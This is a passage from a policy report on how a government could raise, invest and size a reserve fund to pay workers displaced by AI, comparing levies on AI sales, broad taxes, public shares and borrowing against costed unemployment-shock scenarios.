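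Reducing payments over 24 months would be too fast if the shock turned out to be temporary but slow to fade, as after 2008. Congress could let officials pause the reductions while employment was still recovering. Fixed dates are harsher but easier to plan around, and officials would find it hard to justify ending a pause, which might never end if the shock were permanent.

Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, doubts that any of this requires a new kind of program. Most Americans don't have a job at any given time, since they are children, retired or caring for someone, and the welfare state already supports them. On this view, the floor is an ordinary welfare benefit. But the United States offers very little cash to healthy adults without children once their unemployment benefits end, so Congress would still have to create the benefit and find permanent revenue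 for it.

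## Where the money would come from

A temporary reserve and a permanent benefit both need revenue. Chile and Norway are poor models for raising it, because existing laws brought their copper and oil income into the treasury, and the governments only had to decide how much to save.

Profits from AI belong to companies and their shareholders, so a government has to pass a law to collect a larger share before it can put that money into a fund. It could use one of four deposit rules: a levy on AI sales, a broader tax on capital or consumption, a public stake in AI companies, or borrowing to buy assets. These rules differ in how much they raise and whether the money is available when layoffs start.

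### Why wage taxes shrink

Individual income taxes supply about half of US federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third. Wages are the whole base of the payroll tax and most of the base of the income tax.

If she was single, the accountant who earned $90,000 paid about $11,000 in federal income tax, and she and her employer together paid about $13,800 in payroll tax. If an AI service that costs $10,000 a year replaces her, the employer no longer pays her salary or its half of the payroll tax, about $97,000 in total. If all of that becomes income from capital, either for the employer or for the AI company, it yields about $14,500 in tax at the 15 percent rate that Dynan and colleagues estimate for such income. The Treasury used to get $24,800 from her job, so it loses about $10,000 a year before it pays her any benefits.

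A 3 percent levy on the AI service would recover $300 of that. A levy that recovered all of it would roughly double the service's price.

OnLabor, a labor law blog, describes the price of a token (the small unit of data by which AI companies bill their customers) as a wage for machine labor. It notes that companies can write off AI spending but owe payroll tax on employees. The comparison is slightly unfair, since companies can deduct wages too. The tax difference comes from the payroll tax and the faster write-offs for equipment.

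*Public Finance in the Age of AI*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, describes the loss of the tax base in two stages. A stabilization fund belongs to the first, in which AI displaces workers but people still buy most of what the economy produces. A tax on consumption can then replace taxes on wages, because it reaches spending whether the money came from a salary or from shares. In the second stage, AI systems themselves use up a growing share of resources, such as chips and electricity, and taxing what people consume is no longer enough. Governments would then have to tax the systems directly, and the paper treats this as a harvesting problem, in which taking more now leaves less to grow and tax later.

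### A levy that rises with unemployment

Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, links a tax on AI to the job market more directly than any other bill so far. U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) records that he introduced it on August 6 and that it went to two House committees. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a bill-tracking summary, gives the formula. An AI company would owe the larger of two amounts each year:

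*2 percent × the market value of the tokens its models process*

*3 percent × its AI sales, including certain deals with affiliated companies*

A company with $100 million in sales would owe $3 million under the second line, which is based on sales. The first line, based on the value of tokens, would apply only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the sales, which could happen if the company gave a lot of its AI away. If the same company's tokens were worth $200 million, it would owe $4 million. In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar said that taxing the higher amount stops companies from gaming the system by redefining a token.

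The 2 and 3 percent rates apply while a measure called U-4 is at or below 5.0 percent, and both rise by formula above that. U-4 is the unemployment rate expanded to include people who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe there is none for them. It is a better choice than the ordinary rate, which hardly rises in the earlier example of 100 adults if the two displaced workers give up looking. U-4 rises to 7.9 percent whether they give up or not, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics stops counting people in it after a year without searching. U-4 also misses graduates who return to college.

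All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would award grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, such as child care and housing. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money each year could go to training, which Casar has argued is inadequate on its own.

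The bill is a *pay-as-you-go* scheme, which pays for help from current taxes. The trust fund would hold a large balance only if the agency spent much less than it received in good years, but the bill is meant to create jobs from the start. How well revenue would match the need depends on AI sales during the shock.

Suppose taxable AI sales are $200 billion a year and each point of U-4 above 5 percent adds one point to the 3 percent tax rate. This schedule is invented for the example, and the bill's formula may be steeper or flatter. If U-4 then rose from 4.5 to 8 percent, about 6 million more people would be out of work. Paying each of them $20,000 a year would cost $120 billion.

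| | AI sales | Rate | Yearly revenue | Share of the $120 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | $200 billion | 3 percent | $6 billion | |
| AI booms and displaces workers | $600 billion | 6 percent | $36 billion | 30 percent |
| Ordinary recession | $200 billion | 6 percent | $12 billion | 10 percent |
| AI companies go bust | $100 billion | 6 percent | $6 billion | 5 percent |

The levy works best in the second row, the case Casar has in mind. He argues that a tax on AI brings in more as unemployment grows, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. In the last row, the rate doubles but the revenue stays the same.

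### The merit and the cost of waiting

A tax rate that rises with unemployment has the advantage of collecting little money for a disaster that may never come. Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes an AI excise tax, argues that it would be misguided to design policy now as if massive disruption were imminent. Casar's rising schedule partly answers this objection, since most of the tax would apply only if unemployment rose.

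His bill would still collect some money if AI had harmed nobody. Osmonbekov reports that the starting rates apply when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) puts unemployment at 4.3 percent in June 2026. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Rep. Greg Casar's office, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Serena Booth, who says the tax will raise little if Silicon Valley is wrong about AI replacing millions of jobs. Her prediction holds only if AI sells badly. If AI sells well because it makes workers more productive, annual sales could reach a trillion dollars with no job losses, and the levy would collect $30 billion a year.

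Waiting to raise the tax would leave the fund with no reserve on the first day. The tax is annual, so the higher rate might not bring in cash until many months after the layoffs. The tax would also rise in a slump, and McKay and Reis found that raising tax rates to repay debt during a slump destabilizes the economy. A levy this small would do little damage, but it would save few jobs. Casar's office says that the tax would save jobs by offsetting the tax advantage of automating, but for the accountant, a 6 percent levy adds $600 to the price of a service that saves her employer $87,000.

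Treating every recession as an AI problem would also make AI companies pay more after a banking crisis they had no part in, just when some of them might be struggling to raise money. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax, but only in an extraordinary national emergency.

The government could remove the first cost by letting the trust fund borrow. The unemployment system already does this, using federal loans that employers repay later. The fund would pay displaced workers immediately, and the levy would repay the Treasury over the following years. At the revenue in the table, though, repaying one year of payments would take more than three years, even in an AI boom.

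### Other levies, and what critics say about them

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, and called it a reasonable solution though it was not in his economic interest. In a June 2026 essay he also proposed funding a basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, according to Huamani. Neither proposal included a rule for saving the money.

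Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has proposed something closer to a reserve. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) describes his plan as a 10 percent surcharge on token sales, with the proceeds held in a lockbox for displaced workers. The surcharge would raise $20 billion a year on $200 billion of sales.

In September, Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill for an AI Horizon Fund. The fund would use new taxes on AI and digital advertising to pay for worker programs and higher unemployment benefits, according to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (Bramwell, 2026).

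Other proposals would tax data centers. Senator Wyden's August white paper proposes a tax on data center operators' gross receipts and would spend the revenue with priority for people harmed by AI. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion taxed kilowatt-hours. At that rate, collecting 1 percent of today's GDP would take about 170 years. Her bill would also spend the money on land, housing and infrastructure rather than on a stabilization fund.

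Wossnig collects the objections to a token tax, four of them from the writer Dave Friedman. A token is an accounting unit that measures neither work nor value. AI companies write the software that counts tokens, so they can lower the count. The price of a token has been falling about two-hundredfold a year, so a fixed charge per token soon becomes very large relative to the price. And a tax on American providers in effect subsidizes foreign ones.

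Casar's design deals with the first three reasonably well, because it taxes the value of tokens and uses sales as a check. Falling prices would still shrink the tax base. If the AI that replaces the accountant costs only $500 a year, a 3 percent levy collects $15, even though she has still lost her job. The objection about foreign providers depends on whether the tax is based on the seller's location or the customer's. A tax on every sale to an American customer would treat foreign and American providers alike, if the Treasury could collect it from companies with no US office.

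*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax because there may be no sale. The bill would tax a company that runs such a model to cut workforce costs. Officials would then have to decide why the company adopted the software, which is the same problem they would face in deciding whether AI caused a layoff.

Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings warn that a tax on AI alone would do far less than its supporters hope. They argue that it would slow adoption and might not raise enough to matter for the national debt. They would rather reform how the government taxes capital in general.

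### Broader taxes on capital and consumption

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that past economic transformations pushed tax policy away from the tariffs and excise taxes of the early industrial era and toward broader bases. A broad base would also suit a stabilization fund because it can raise more money at a lower rate. Consumer spending is about two-thirds of GDP, and a 1 percent tax on half of it would raise about $100 billion a year, or somewhat less after allowing for its effects on other taxes. The 3 percent levy on $200 billion of AI sales would raise $6 billion.

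A consumption tax also raises steady revenue, because spending falls much less than company profits in a recession. But everyone pays it, including the cashier who may later need the fund, and it takes a larger share of her income than of a shareholder's. Workers would be saving for their own insurance, as they do through their employers under unemployment insurance. That might be acceptable for a reserve that pays them back, but it would not move income from the owners of AI to the people AI displaces.

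A tax on capital would bring in more during an AI boom. Under current law, much of the money could come too late or not at all, because shareholders can delay tax on their gains or avoid it at death. Steve Wamhoff, Joe Hughes and Erika Frankel of the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy propose taxing large gains as they build up or when they pass to heirs. If gains were taxed as they built up, at the present top rate of 23.8 percent, a founder whose shares gained $10 billion in a year would owe about $2.4 billion, and the fund would have the money during the boom.

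Revenue from capital taxes is far less steady than revenue from consumption taxes. Federal revenue from capital gains fell by more than two-thirds between 2007 and 2009. A tax on yearly gains would be even less steady, because the government would have to allow for losses, either by paying refunds or by letting people deduct losses later. A fund that relied on such a tax would need to save nearly everything it received in the boom.

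The Tax Foundation's Andrew Lautz, Richard DiSalvo and Garrett Watson would rather tax the profits from data centers than limit write-offs for them, because they fear that limits would drive construction overseas. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also worries about losing data centers, but thinks companies would build them in the United States without subsidies. Ending subsidies would free some money without obviously hurting the workers a fund is meant to help.

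### Whether any of this reaches AI profits

Wossnig simulated an economy in which AI and robots gradually take over work and the government pays everyone a basic income. Each household earns wages and a return on its wealth, and every payment by one party is received by another. Robots earn an ordinary competitive return, while AI earns a *rent*, an extra profit its owner can make because nobody else has the same model.

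When the government promised the basic income without a large enough tax base, its debt grew without limit. This happens when the interest rate is above the growth rate. If debt equals a year's GDP, interest is 5 percent and growth is 2 percent, the debt rises to about 103 percent of GDP in a year even if taxes cover all other spending, and each new deficit adds to the next year's interest. Governments that taxed enough stayed solvent, and some built up a public share fund from their surpluses. Who owned the capital made little difference to solvency.

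Which taxes would be enough depends on where the AI companies are. The main version of the model resembles Britain, where an American or Chinese company owns the AI and collects a license fee. British firms can deduct the fee from their profits, so corporate tax doesn't reach it. A tax on computing largely misses it too, because some of the servers are abroad and most of the value is in the AI model. A tax on AI sales to British customers would reach it, as would a tax withheld from the fee as it leaves the country. For the United States, where the owners live, Wossnig finds that progressive taxes and wealth taxes would be enough.

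So the short version of the finding, that a safety net is affordable only if taxes reach AI profits, is fair for a permanent basic income in a country that imports its AI. It rests on several assumptions:

- The economy always produces as much as it can, so nobody in the model loses a job because other people stop spending.
- Shares are always worth what the underlying capital cost, which rules out bubbles and crashes.
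- The AI rent stays at about an eighth of output. Wossnig considers this cautious and thinks a quarter is possible, or close to half in an extreme case.
- Each result is an average over only 10 to 12 runs.

The first two assumptions rule out the sudden shocks a stabilization fund is meant for, so the simulation cannot show how a reserve would perform in one. It is evidence about what has to replace the fund after a few years, when temporary payments have become a permanent benefit.

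### Public shares in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, S. 4825, would have the government collect the tax in shares. Each covered company would have to issue new shares until the Treasury holds half of all its shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and the existing owners' stake would fall to half of the company.

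Osmonbekov describes this as a one-time tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the text covers any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI models, AI data centers, the chips that go in them or advanced robotics. That would include the chipmakers and the large cloud companies, which would have 90 days to split off their AI businesses. The tax would also not be one-time, because whenever a covered company later issued more shares, for instance to pay its staff, it would owe the Treasury an equal number.

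A major advantage of using public shares as the deposit rule is that the fund would be large from its first year. A half stake in a company worth $1 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in June 2026, would be worth $500 billion. No levy proposed in Congress would raise that much, even over decades.

The bill authorizes Congress to spend 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year, here $25 billion, or about $73 per American. But it also provides that no payout may require the fund to sell shares, and fast-growing AI companies pay few dividends. If dividends were 1 percent, the fund would receive $5 billion in cash. Its managers would have to sell shares voluntarily, or Congress would have to find the other $20 billion. The title of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives a monthly figure, but the bill promises no amount. Paying every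 American $1,000 a month from a 5 percent payout would require a fund of about $82 trillion, more than two and a half times US GDP.

The payout also depends on share prices, averaged over the 12 months of the fiscal year, rather than on unemployment, so a crash would cut it almost at once. In this report's terms, Sanders has designed a savings fund, not a stabilization fund. Alaska's oil fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid each resident $3,284 in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023, a 60 percent drop, though need had not fallen by a similar amount.

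Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the bill combines government ownership of an industry with a new system of regulation. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint people to company boards, who could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit. That may be good policy, but it would probably lower the value of the fund's shares. The $200 million threshold creates another problem. An AI company with $199 million in receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe a 50% stake, so a small company would have a strong reason to stop growing or sell itself to a larger one.

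Public opinion may be more favorable. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans supported moving half of AI companies' stock into such a fund. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, points out that a fund's owning shares in a company does not make the company pay for the jobs it displaces. The Trump administration has bought stakes in companies such as Intel through about 30 deals worth $27 billion, but no rule directs the income to workers.

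### Borrowing to buy assets

A government that doesn't want to tax anyone yet could fill the fund on the first day by selling bonds and investing the proceeds. If the United States borrowed $300 billion, about 1 percent of GDP, at 4 percent and bought shares that returned 7 percent, it would gain about $9 billion a year on average. But if share prices halved just before the layoffs began, the fund would hold $150 billion and the government would still owe $300 billion.

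If the fund bought Treasury bonds instead, the government would only be lending to itself. Borrowing in advance therefore makes sense only for a government that expects to lose access to lenders or wants to bet on AI. A country that imports its AI and sells office services abroad has a fairly good reason to make that bet. Its workers lose if American AI companies do well, and owning shares in those companies would give the country some of the gain.

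If the government waited for the capital-share trigger that Dynan and colleagues suggest before buying shares, it would probably pay a higher price that already reflected the profits investors expected.

The table compares the deposit rules after five years without a shock, using the same $200 billion of AI sales.

| Deposit rule | In the fund after five years | What happens in the shock |
|---|---|---|
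| Flat 3 percent levy on AI sales, saved | $30 billion | New revenue follows AI sales |
| Levy that rises with unemployment, spent as it arrives | Almost nothing | Revenue rises, some months late |
| 1 percent tax on half of consumer spending, saved | About $500 billion | New revenue dips slightly |
| Half the shares of AI companies worth $1 trillion | $500 billion in shares, little cash | Depends on share prices |
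| Borrowing $300 billion to buy assets | $300 billion, and as much debt | Cash at once, at whatever price the assets fetch |

Only the broad tax builds a large reserve without borrowing or betting on AI shares. It is also the one voters would notice at the checkout every day for five years, to protect against job losses that might not happen.

### What the fund should hold

The argument for AI shares is that they would insure the fund. If AI replaces office workers on a large scale, the companies that sell it should become more valuable, so the fund would grow just as claims came in. The argument against them is that the job losses might come from an investment bust, which would shrink the fund. Companies are spending enormous sums on data centers, and if the profits disappoint, construction stops, share prices fall, shareholders spend less and people lose their jobs for reasons unrelated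 to automation.

Something similar happened after 2000, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters in two and a half years and US unemployment rose from about 4 percent to above 6 percent.

AI could also displace many workers without making AI companies rich, a possibility that neither argument covers. This could happen if competition among AI companies and free open-weight models drove the price of AI down to the cost of providing it. The gains would then go to the companies that use AI and to their customers. The fund would receive some of those gains if it held a broad range of shares, but not if it held only AI shares.

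Suppose a fund starts with $300 billion and needs $400 billion if AI displaces workers, or $250 billion in a bust. AI shares double in the first case, stay flat if competition erodes profits, and fall by 60 percent in the bust.

| Billion dollars | Displacement, AI profits soar | Displacement, AI profits flat | AI bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | 400 | 400 | 250 |
| All in short-term Treasury bonds | 300 | 300 | 300 |
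| A quarter in AI shares, the rest in bonds | 375 | 300 | 255 |
| All in AI shares | 600 | 300 | 120 |

With these numbers, a modest holding of AI shares looks best. It nearly covers the first case and still lasts through the bust, while a fund entirely in AI shares would be half empty when people needed it. Other assumptions would favor another mix, and nobody knows the odds of the three cases. But a fund that owned only AI shares, as Sanders's would at the start, would work only if the first case happened.

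Even a diversified fund can lose heavily if AI shares collapse. In a stress test published in 2025 by the managers of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, a collapse in AI shares spread to other markets and the fund lost about a third of its value, although it holds roughly a quarter of its money in bonds. At the fund's present size of about 22.5 trillion kroner, a loss of a third would lower the 3 percent spending limit to 450 billion, some 160 billion less than the government plans to use in 2027. Norway could spread that adjustment over several years, but a fund meant to pay displaced workers within months would not have that time.

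The federal government already has a stake in AI through its taxes on profits and capital gains. That revenue falls in a bust, so any AI shares in the fund would lose value at the same time. This is a reason for the United States to hold fewer AI shares than a country like Britain, whose tax system captures little of the boom.

A sensible fund would probably keep at least the first year of payments in short-term Treasury bonds, which it can sell in a day without much loss, and put some of the rest in a broad mix of shares. It would also need a written rule for selling shares as they rise and buying bonds with the proceeds. Without one, its managers would have to justify to Congress selling their best-performing investment during a boom.

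## How large the reserve would have to be

A fund that keeps at least a year of payments in safe bonds must estimate what those payments will cost, which depends on how many people lose their jobs. Governments and economists have three ways to choose a reserve size without knowing that number. They can save enough to get through the worst years on record, save enough to cover all but the rarest losses, or keep adding money until the next dollar would cost more to hold than it is likely to be worth.

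### The worst years on record

The U.S. Department of Labor judges the states' unemployment accounts by their worst years. Its measure, the *Average High Cost Multiple*, takes three steps:

*reserve ratio = account balance ÷ a year's total wages in the state*

*benefit cost rate = benefits paid in a year ÷ total wages in that year*

*Average High Cost Multiple = reserve ratio ÷ average of the three highest benefit cost rates in the last 20 years*

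Dividing by wages allows comparisons between small and large states, and between a balance today and benefits in 2009. An account with a multiple of 1.0 could pay benefits for one year at the average rate of the three worst years. In the mid-1990s, a federal advisory council recommended a minimum multiple of 1.0.

Arizona, for example, began 2026 with $1.82 billion, which is 0.94 percent of its yearly wages. Benefits in its three worst years averaged 1.04 percent of wages, so its multiple is 0.90 and the money would last almost 11 months in a bad recession. If benefits stayed at the current 0.18 percent of wages a year, it would last more than five years.

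A balance can also be too small even when it is a record in dollars. Wisconsin's account is large enough for employers to get the state's lowest tax rates, but the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development (2026) notes that the record balance is still below a multiple of 1.0. The threshold for those rates is a dollar amount, and wages have grown since the state set it.

This method assumes that the next shock will be no worse than the last few. There is no past AI shock to measure against, and ordinary recessions are a doubtful substitute because they hit different people. The average weekly unemployment benefit fell from $356 in 2019 to $308 in 2020, probably because so many of the people laid off were low-paid. If AI displaced accountants and programmers, the average benefit would rise toward each state's cap. A reserve sized by the multiple would also cover only one bad year.

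### All but the rarest losses

A government can instead pick a probability, such as 95 percent, and save enough to cover its losses with that probability. Minnesota's budget office bases its yearly reserve recommendation on how much the state's tax revenue has varied in the past. Economists do something similar for countries that export oil and metals. In *How Much Is Enough?* (2006), Ulrich Bartsch of the International Monetary Fund simulated many possible paths for Nigeria's oil revenue to estimate how large a fund would have to be to last through them. For example, if the shortfall stayed below $8 billion in 95 of 100 simulated paths, a fund of $8 billion would give 95 percent protection.

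The reserve is hard to size because the fund exists for rare cases, and even a long record contains few of them. CBO (2026) estimated a two-thirds chance that US unemployment in 2026 would be between 3.9 and 5.4 percent. Under a bell curve fitted to that range, unemployment would be 3 points or more above the middle less than once in ten thousand years. But average annual unemployment rose by 3.5 points from 2008 to 2009 and by 4.4 points from 2019 to 2020. So planners can't use CBO's range to size a reserve for a bad year, although it is a reasonable guide to an ordinary one.

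AI has caused no sudden loss of jobs in the four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By the usual 95 percent standard, that record is consistent with any yearly chance of such a loss from zero to 53 percent, because even at 53 percent, four years in a row without one would happen one time in 20. This calculation assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year, which is hard to believe while AI systems improve so quickly.

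### Idle money against an empty fund

The remaining method comes from the theory of *precautionary saving*, which explains why households that might lose income, and might not be able to borrow, keep some money in the bank. Patricio Arrau and Stijn Claessens applied it to commodity funds in a 1992 World Bank paper. It extends the test for whether to save at all, *p × b > c*, to every additional dollar. As the fund grows, fewer shocks are large enough to reach the last dollar in it, so the chance of needing that dollar falls. The fund is the right size, *R*, when

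*p(R) × b = c*

Here *p(R)* is the yearly chance of a shock that would use up more than *R*, and *c* is the yearly cost of holding a dollar. The gain *b* is how much more a dollar is worth to people after the fund has run out than in ordinary times. In the simplest version of the model,

*b = (1 − d)^(−γ) − 1*

where *d* is the share by which people's spending falls when payments stop, and *γ* measures how much they mind the fall. Economists often set *γ* between 2 and 4. With the 12 percent drop that Ganong and Noel measured, *b* is 0.29 with *γ* at 2 and 0.67 with *γ* at 4. If holding a dollar costs one cent a year, the government should keep saving until the yearly chance of needing more is down to 3.4 percent in the first case and 1.5 percent in the second.

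This method also needs probabilities that nobody has. Its advantage is that it shows how much the size of the reserve depends on them, once the cost of each shock has been estimated.

### What a shock would cost

The cost of paying displaced workers is the product of four numbers:

*cost = extra unemployed × share covered × yearly benefit × years*

The labor force had 170.7 million people in October, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so one percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people. The Labor Department expects the average unemployment benefit to be $465 a week in fiscal 2026, or about $24,200 a year. That is 36 percent of average private-sector pay, which was $1,307 a week in October. With a rounded benefit of $25,000 and everyone covered, one extra point of unemployment for one year costs

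*1.7 million × 100 percent × $25,000 × 1 = $42.5 billion*

The White House's *Analytical Perspectives Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) projects a 2026 GDP of $32.5 trillion, so each point costs about 0.13 percent of GDP a year.

Data from the existing unemployment system provide a check on the formula. The U.S. Department of Labor expects 5.8 million people to start benefits in fiscal 2026 and to collect them for an average of 15.2 weeks. At $465 a week, that comes to $41 billion, which matches the department's forecast. These figures also imply that the system pays about 1.7 million of the 6.8 million unemployed at any one time, so the share covered is only a quarter.

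The share is that low partly because fewer than half of the unemployed in October (3.2 million of 7.1 million) had lost a job or finished a temporary one. The others had quit, or were entering or returning to the labor force. Two million of the unemployed had been out of work for 27 weeks or more, past the limit for regular benefits in most states. Coverage rises when layoffs are the main cause of unemployment, and the same calculation gives about two-thirds for fiscal 2020. Full coverage would suit a fund meant to reach graduates who have never had a job.

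The unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November. A 3-point rise would take it to 7 percent, a little below the average for fiscal 2020. A 5-point rise would take it to 9 percent, close to the level of 2009 to 2011. A 10-point rise would take it to 14 percent, which the United States has not had for more than a month since the Great Depression. The table assumes that the whole rise comes on the first day and that the fund receives no new money.

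| | 3 points for one year | 5 points for two years | 10 points for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unemployed | 5.1 million | 8.5 million | 17 million |
| Cost per year | $128 billion | $213 billion | $425 billion |
| Total cost | $128 billion | $425 billion | $2,125 billion |
| Total as a share of GDP | 0.4 percent | 1.3 percent | 6.5 percent |
| Reserve of 1 percent of GDP ($325 billion) | Lasts | Runs out in month 19 | Runs out in month 10 |
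| Reserve of 2 percent ($650 billion) | Lasts | Lasts | Runs out in month 19 |
| Reserve of 5 percent ($1,626 billion) | Lasts | Lasts | Runs out in month 46 |

Interest would not change these results much. The Labor Department expects the average benefit to grow by about 3.5 percent a year to 2031, slightly more than the state accounts earn. Only a broad new tax would help much. A 3 percent tax on $200 billion of AI sales would pay for only about five days a year of the 10-point shock.

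A slower shock is easier to cover. If unemployment took two years to rise by 10 points and then stayed there until the end of the fifth year, the total would fall to $1.7 trillion, and a reserve of 5 percent of GDP would last until month 58.

The 10-point shock is also much larger than any in the scenarios of Dynan and colleagues. Even in the most severe one, about 10 million people lose their jobs over thirty years.

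To apply the precautionary method to these totals, suppose each year has a 3 percent chance of the 5-point shock and a 0.5 percent chance of the 10-point shock, and the cutoff is 1.5 percent. The chance of needing more than $128 billion is then 3.5 percent, so the government should save more than that. The chance of needing more than $425 billion is 0.5 percent, so it should stop at that amount, which is 1.3 percent of GDP. But if the chance of the 10-point shock is 2 percent, it should save $2.1 trillion. Nobody can tell a yearly chance of 0.5 percent from one of 2 percent, yet the ideal reserve is five times as large in the second case.

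The ideal federal reserve would be smaller than these figures suggest, because the government could borrow when the money ran out.

### How long the shock lasts

The formula multiplies four numbers, so doubling any one of them doubles the cost, but some could plausibly vary more than others. The table starts with a shock of 5 points for two years, which costs $425 billion, and changes one number at a time.

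| Assumption | Low value | Cost | High value | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 1 | $213 billion | 5 | $1,063 billion |
| Share covered | 25 percent | $106 billion | 100 percent | $425 billion |
| Extra unemployment | 3 points | $255 billion | 10 points | $850 billion |
| Yearly benefit | $25,000 (37 percent of average pay) | $425 billion | $51,000 (75 percent of average pay) | $867 billion |

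The length of the shock has the largest effect on the size of the reserve. It changes the cost fivefold here, and it could exceed five years if the jobs never came back. Coverage has nearly as large an effect, but Congress decides who is covered and sets the benefit, while nobody decides how long a shock lasts.

The recession of 2007–09 shows how much a slow recovery costs. Average unemployment was 4.6 percent in 2007 and did not return to that level until 2017. The yearly excess over 4.6 percent from 2008 to 2016 adds up to about 24 percentage points. At $42.5 billion a point, a repeat would cost about $1 trillion, or 3.1 percent of GDP, more than twice as much as 5 extra points for two years. A reserve of 2 percent of GDP would run out around the start of the fifth year, when unemployment in the actual recovery was still above 8 percent.

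The pandemic shock was shorter than the financial crisis but more expensive. Unemployment exceeded its 2019 level by a total of only 6 percentage points over 2020 and 2021, an increase that would cost about $255 billion today. Including the emergency programs, the government spent about $845 billion in fiscal 2020 and 2021, around 4 percent of a year's GDP at the time, though some of that went to people who would have been unemployed anyway. The financial crisis was therefore the worst episode on record by unemployment, while the pandemic was the worst by spending.

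Limiting how long each person can collect would protect the fund from a long shock by passing the cost to workers. If the same 17 million people stayed out of work for five years, the 10-point shock would cost the fund $213 billion with a 26-week limit and about $640 billion with the 78 weeks that Wyden's bill probably allows. The larger figure is slightly less than a reserve of 2 percent of GDP. The cost would be higher in practice, because as some people found work, others would lose it and start new claims.

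The formula also underestimates the cost because it counts only the extra unemployed. A fund that ignores why people lost their jobs can't tell them apart from the 6.8 million who were already looking for work. If the fund paid everyone who was unemployed, and the regular system kept contributing its usual $41 billion a year, 5 extra points of unemployment for two years would cost the fund about $685 billion, not $425 billion. A reserve of 2 percent of GDP would no longer be enough. The cost of 3 extra points for a year would double. Extra spending on regular benefits would offset part of these increases, since those benefits would cover many laid-off workers for their first 26 weeks.

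The formula also omits people who stop looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that the labor force shrank by 1 million in a year, and that the unemployment rate fell in November because people left the labor force. Many of them presumably retired or left the country, and nothing ties the decline to AI. But 6 million people outside the labor force said in October that they wanted a job, compared with 7.1 million who were officially unemployed. Paying a million of them would cost another $25 billion a year.

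### What existing reserves would cover

No reserve the United States now holds comes close to these sums. The table shows how long each would last if it covered the whole shock and nothing else.

| Reserve | Amount | Share of US GDP | 5-point shock | 10-point shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State unemployment accounts, end of 2025 | $75 billion | 0.23 percent | 4 months | 2 months |
| The same accounts after subtracting federal loans | $54 billion | 0.17 percent | 3 months | 6 weeks |
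| Federal extended-benefits account, if filled to its legal limit | $49 billion | 0.15 percent | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| State rainy day funds, recent years | About $160 billion | 0.5 percent | 9 months | 4 to 5 months |
| A US fund as large, relative to GDP, as Chile's in 2008 | About $3.3 trillion | 10 percent | 15 years | Almost 8 years |

The unemployment accounts must still pay ordinary claims, and states would need their rainy day funds to replace lost taxes. Each state also has its own unemployment account. Alaska has a multiple of 2.45, the highest of the states discussed here, but its $820 million can't pay claims in California, which began 2026 with $20 million and was still in debt from the pandemic. A 5-point shock would put about a million Californians out of work. At $25,000 a year each, the state's balance would pay them for about seven hours before California had to borrow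 again.

Chile's fund at its peak could have covered every scenario in the table, but it took a copper boom to fill it. By the start of 2020 the fund had fallen to between 4 and 5 percent of GDP, comparable to the largest reserve tested above. The government spent most of that in two years, though it went to the whole budget and not only to people out of work. At the 2021 rate of withdrawal, the rest would have lasted less than five months.

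A reserve of 5 percent of GDP, or $1.6 trillion, would also be expensive to hold. At one cent per dollar, it would cost $16 billion a year, more than a third of what the whole unemployment system pays out in a normal year. A reserve of 1 percent of GDP would cost about $3 billion a year.

### A reserve that lasts a fixed number of months

Since duration is both the most important number and the hardest to guess, a fund could leave it out. The law would promise payments for a set period, long enough for Congress to pass something permanent, and the reserve would only have to cover that period:

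*reserve = monthly cost × number of months*

| Months covered | 3 extra points | 5 extra points | 10 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $128 billion (0.4 percent of GDP) | $213 billion (0.7 percent) | $425 billion (1.3 percent) |
| 18 | $191 billion (0.6 percent) | $319 billion (1.0 percent) | $638 billion (2.0 percent) |
| 36 | $383 billion (1.2 percent) | $638 billion (2.0 percent) | $1,275 billion (3.9 percent) |

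Officials would still have to guess how many people would lose work, but they would know within months whether unemployment had risen by 5 points or 10. They might need years to learn whether it would fall again. A reserve of 2 percent of GDP would give Congress three years to act if unemployment rose by 5 points, and a year and a half if it rose by 10.

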